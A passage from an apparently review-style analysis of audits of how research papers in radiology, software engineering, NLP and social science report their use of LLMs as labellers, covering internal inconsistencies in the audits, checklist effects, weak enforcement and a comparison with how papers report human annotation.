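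The audits also cover only papers written before GUIDE-LLM appeared in June 2026. Huo and colleagues ran their search in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Korn and colleagues think many of the papers in their sample were written by mid-2024, before software engineering had its own LLM guidelines.

### Figures that disagree within an audit

Several audits contain small inconsistencies of their own.

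| Audit | Figures that disagree | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 41 papers (16.7%) or 34 papers (13.8%) gave settings such as temperature | The lower figure may cover temperature alone; the counts for the two periods add up to 41 |
| Suh and colleagues | An ethics board approved "39 of 124" early studies, given as 42.9% | The percentage is of the 91 papers that mentioned ethics review |
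| Korn and colleagues | 69.58% or 57.69% gave prompts word for word | The higher figure includes papers that gave only some of their prompts |
| Desai and colleagues | 39 or 38 tasks compared the labels with an accepted measurement | Unclear |
| Baumann and colleagues | "Only four papers" mention the risk of false conclusions, followed by five citations | Unclear |
| Huo and colleagues | 135 of 137 papers tested ChatGPT, given as 99.3% and 98.5% | 98.5% is correct |

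Only the difference between the two prompt figures, which correspond to 199 and 165 papers, is large enough to matter. The lower figure, 57.69%, is more comparable to the 41.1% in radiology because Suh and colleagues put papers that gave only examples of their prompts in a separate category. The great majority of radiology papers did not give settings, whether the number that did was 34 or 41.

### Reporting before and after a checklist

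Suh and colleagues also tested whether reporting improved after TRIPOD-LLM appeared online on 25 July 2024. They compared the papers published before that date with those published on or after it.

| Detail | Before (124 papers) | After (122 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Access date | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Settings such as temperature | 13.7% | 19.7% |
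| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Examples of prompts only | 25.8% | 40.2% |
| No prompts | 22.6% | 29.5% |

No reporting item improved significantly. The fall in papers that gave their full prompts was the only difference that remained significant after correction for 27 comparisons. A rise in papers that gave examples of their prompts matched about two thirds of this fall, and a rise in papers that gave no prompts matched the rest.

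A checklist that asks for prompts seems unlikely to make authors withhold them. Suh's team found no significant trend in prompt reporting within either period, so the fall does not look like a steady decline. The mix of papers may have changed. For instance, the share using real hospital data rose from 38% to 45%, although this difference was not significant. Teams with hospital data may be more reluctant to publish prompts that contain parts of patients' records, but the audit did not test this.

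The follow-up lasted just over five months, which is too short for a fair test. Journals often take months to review a paper, and Suh and colleagues sorted papers by publication date, not submission date. A paper published in September 2024 was probably submitted before TRIPOD-LLM existed. The other checklist in the audit, MI-CLEAR-LLM, appeared only on 12 September. The version of TRIPOD-LLM in *Nature Medicine* is dated 2025, after the last paper in the sample.

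The sample was also too small to reliably detect a moderate improvement. The share of papers that gave an exact version rose by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 13. Given the strict significance threshold, the audit would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the share had risen from 27% to about half. The data make a large early effect unlikely, but they cannot show whether the checklist will help over several years.

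In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences introduced a responsible research checklist that covers human annotation. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to record how 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 described 2,667 human annotation tasks. They scored each task by dividing the number of details the paper reported by the number that applied, so omitting agreement between annotators did not lower the score of a task with only one annotator.

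They then fitted an interrupted time series to the scores. The standard form of this model is

score = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − 2022)*D*,

where *t* is the year and *D* is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient *c* measures any jump when the checklist arrives, and *d* measures any change in the yearly trend.

Scores rose steadily until 2021, jumped slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from the checklist. They suggest that it may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because the NeurIPS conference had introduced a similar one in 2021. They also considered whether the slowdown came from the growing number of papers that use people to evaluate models, which describe their annotation less fully. This cannot fully explain the slowdown, because scores for annotation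 that creates datasets levelled off at about the same time.

This test has weaknesses too. It has only four years of data on each side of the change and no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist. Without the checklist, the rise might have stopped or continued at the old pace.

Korn and colleagues found that reporting in software engineering was improving slightly even before the field had LLM guidelines. The median paper met between 4.5 and 6 of their 11 reporting items, depending on the year.

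### Rules that nobody checks

Some publishers and conferences already have reporting rules, including the ACL and NeurIPS checklists and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) policy on reporting AI use. These rules are fairly general. A paper might comply with the ACM policy by naming ChatGPT and its task, without giving the model snapshot or the prompt. Desai and colleagues want journals to go further and require authors to disclose the model, prompt and other parts of the instrument, define the concept, and document how they validated the labels. They compare this with survey research, where journals expect authors to report their questions and sampling procedures.

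Enforcement seems weak. Mei and colleagues report that authors complete conference checklists without outside validation and that referees rarely audit the answers. Even a check at publication may not be enough, as Angermeir and colleagues found with software engineering's badges for reusable materials.

In the survey by Korn and colleagues, 82% of committee members considered the exact model version essential. If three of them were chosen at random to referee a paper, there would be a 99% chance that at least one held this view. Yet 84% of the accepted papers do not give an exact version. Respondents may be stricter than other referees, or they may have become stricter since they reviewed these papers. If neither is true, referees must often accept papers that lack a detail they consider essential.

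Korn and colleagues blame missing details on page limits and on authors who treat the wording of a prompt as a technicality. They add that referees give inconsistent feedback, since about a third do not consider the exact prompt essential. They suggest listing these details on the review form so that every referee has to look for them.

Editors could also automate a first check. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300 running an LLM on 1,995 candidate papers, or about €4 each. On a test set of 41 papers, its labels matched the final human labels on 80% of entries, about as often as two people agreed with each other. An error in one entry out of five is too many for automatic rejection, but an editor could use the output to decide where to look.

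### Whether human annotation meets the same standard

Researchers who use LLMs can fairly reply that human annotation never met the standard critics hold them to. Two audits of language technology papers provide a way to test this. The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues covers tasks including dataset creation and model evaluation. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by models.

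| Detail | LLMs | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the labeller | Model name: 100% in radiology, 92% in software engineering | How the authors recruited annotators: 90% of tasks; their expertise: 87% |
| Instructions | Full prompts: 41% in radiology, 58% in software engineering | Released guidelines: 34% of tasks |
| Preparation | Refinement of the prompt: 45% in software engineering | Training of annotators: 19% of tasks |
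| Consistency | Agreement between repeated answers: 11% in radiology | Agreement between annotators: 46% of papers |

The comparison is rough because the fields and definitions differ. Even the two audits of human annotation give different figures for how often guidelines are reported. Kunilovskaya and colleagues put it at 34% of tasks, while Mei and colleagues, who gave credit for any information about an item, however brief, put it at around half of papers.

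Still, the reply is largely right about the facts. Papers usually describe human annotators in general terms, such as "crowdworkers" or "experts", which is closer to naming a model than to giving its snapshot. They often omit the annotators' instructions and usually omit their training. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details and expected 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13. Agreement is the only item in the table that papers clearly report more often for human annotation than for language models.

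Researchers rely on human labels to measure an LLM's errors, so poor reporting of human annotation is a weak excuse for poor reporting in LLM studies. If a paper gives few details about either the model or the people who checked it, readers can't judge the labels or the error rate. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers that evaluate models describe their human annotation less fully than papers that create datasets. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in papers that use people to check LLM judges. In social science, five of the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed validated an LLM against human labels without reporting how well the human coders agreed.

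Reporting on an LLM is also easier in some ways than reporting on human annotators. A snapshot name, a prompt and the dates fit in a few lines or a small file and rarely raise privacy concerns, unless the prompt contains confidential material. Details about annotators can be sensitive, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing authors to collect personal data that a study does not need. They want standards for LLM annotation to match those for human annotation and to cover the exact model, the prompts and decision rules, sampling settings and validation.

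Reporting on human annotators doesn't have to take much space either. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own annotation as a template for other authors. It gives their coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, whereas their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Because they reported these figures, a referee could find the mismatch and ask them to correct it.
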